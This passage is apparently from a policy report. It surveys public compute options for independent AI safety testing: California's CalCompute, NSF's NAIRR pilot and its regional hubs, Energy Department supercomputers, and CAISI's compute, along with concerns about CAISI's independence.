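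The nonprofit's funding request also argues that small institutions holding health or education records could process them on a public machine under publicly agreed terms, without negotiating an expensive contract with a company. An essay by the CalCompute Initiative treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 as a warning, and argues that the public's rights are poorly protected when a handful of private companies own the most powerful systems and answer mainly to shareholders and federal procurement offices. The state itself depends on one of these companies to some extent, since its agencies now use Anthropic's Claude at a 50% discount.

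These views conflict more over who should have priority than over who should have access. Evaluators need a lot of compute when a new model comes out and much less between releases, so a cluster only for testing would often be idle. Others could use it between releases, provided that evaluators could interrupt them. A cluster with many kinds of user would probably also have more support in the Legislature, which matters because the project has already been dropped from one budget.

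The wider purpose could leave testing with only the compute that other uses don't take. Applicants to Britain's AIRR compete on priorities such as fusion energy and medical research, which are a poor fit for an independent evaluator. CalCompute's planners could avoid this by reserving a share of compute for testing in the terms of use, which the statute already directs them to draft.

### The National AI Research Resource

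The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the best-known federal programme and the closest to what CalCompute's supporters want. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024 with 26 corporate and nonprofit partners. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources, and the pilot also includes government supercomputers. Researchers, teachers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses can apply.

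Nagar and Eaves estimated 5,000 H100s for the pilot, based on a total of about 3.77 exaFLOP/s. At the chip's usual 16-bit peak, that total would be closer to 3,800 H100s, so they probably used the figure for a slower version of the chip. Either number is small for a whole country's researchers but large for testing. One per cent of 3,800 chips, running all year, would provide about 330,000 GPU-hours, more than six times the largest grant on the EU's Fast Lane.

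NAIRR allows safety testing and at first prioritised it. The pilot's first call for projects asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the testing and evaluation of AI systems. It is unclear how much of the compute went to such work. The donated credits also pose a problem for some tests, because a researcher who used Microsoft's credits to examine OpenAI's models would be relying on a company that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

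In September 2026 the NSF launched an operations centre. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the centre will help the agency expand access to the compute and other resources that researchers need to develop AI. A permanent centre could make access more reliable than a pilot that depends on donors. But the stated aim is to support AI development, and the NSF would have to decide separately whether to set aside any capacity for testing AI.

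### Regional hubs and Energy Department machines

A month earlier, the NSF had announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will form partnerships to give researchers, students and educators more access to compute and data. The stated goals are scientific discovery and a skilled workforce. They do not include safety testing, although a hub could presumably support a university project that evaluates models.

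The full $100 million would buy about 3,300 H100s at $30,000 each, leaving nothing for servers, electricity or staff. Divided among several regions, the money will fund fairly small clusters, but these will be enough to test open-weight models. California could try to use the programme to help start CalCompute. It would have to present the project mainly as scientific infrastructure, which fits Romo's view of CalCompute better than GovOps's.

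The Department of Energy has far more powerful machines. Researchers can apply through its INCITE programme for time on its supercomputers, including Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. INCITE supports scientific research generally, so a study of AI safety could compete for time, but the programme reserves no share for such work. There is no public evidence that the department has evaluated a closed model on its supercomputers, although Venado runs OpenAI's o3 for other research.

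| Programme | Compute | Is safety testing allowed? | Is there money for it? | Actual testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | About 3,800–5,000 H100s | Yes | Early calls for projects included it | Amount unclear |
| NSF operations centre | Expands access to other machines | Probably | None announced specifically | None known yet |
| NSF regional hubs | Not yet built | Probably | Not a stated aim | None yet |
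| Energy Department's INCITE | Frontier and other supercomputers | Probably, by competition | No reserved share | Unclear |
| CAISI | Cloud-based servers, total unpublished | Yes, it is a main task | Yes | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

### The federal testers' compute

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the only body in the table with a clear duty to evaluate frontier models, but there is no public figure for how much compute it has. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 lists the types of chip in its servers but not the number of chips. No large federal research programme publicly promises CAISI a share of its machines, whereas Britain's Roadmap does promise AISI a share.

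This may not matter much for testing what open-weight models can do, because one server can run even a large model. More accelerators would help most with research that involves training or fine-tuning models, and NAIRR or the Energy Department could provide the computing time for it without building anything new.

Politics may threaten CAISI's independence more than a shortage of chips does. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A White House that wanted American companies to look safe, or Chinese ones to look weak, would have an interest in which results the centre published and when.

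Researchers outside the federal government could check CAISI's evaluations of open-weight models. A university with a few servers from NAIRR or a state cluster could download the models and repeat CAISI's public tests without permission from CAISI or the developers. It could not repeat private tests such as PortBench unless CAISI shared the questions, but it could write its own tests and see whether the models ranked in the same order.
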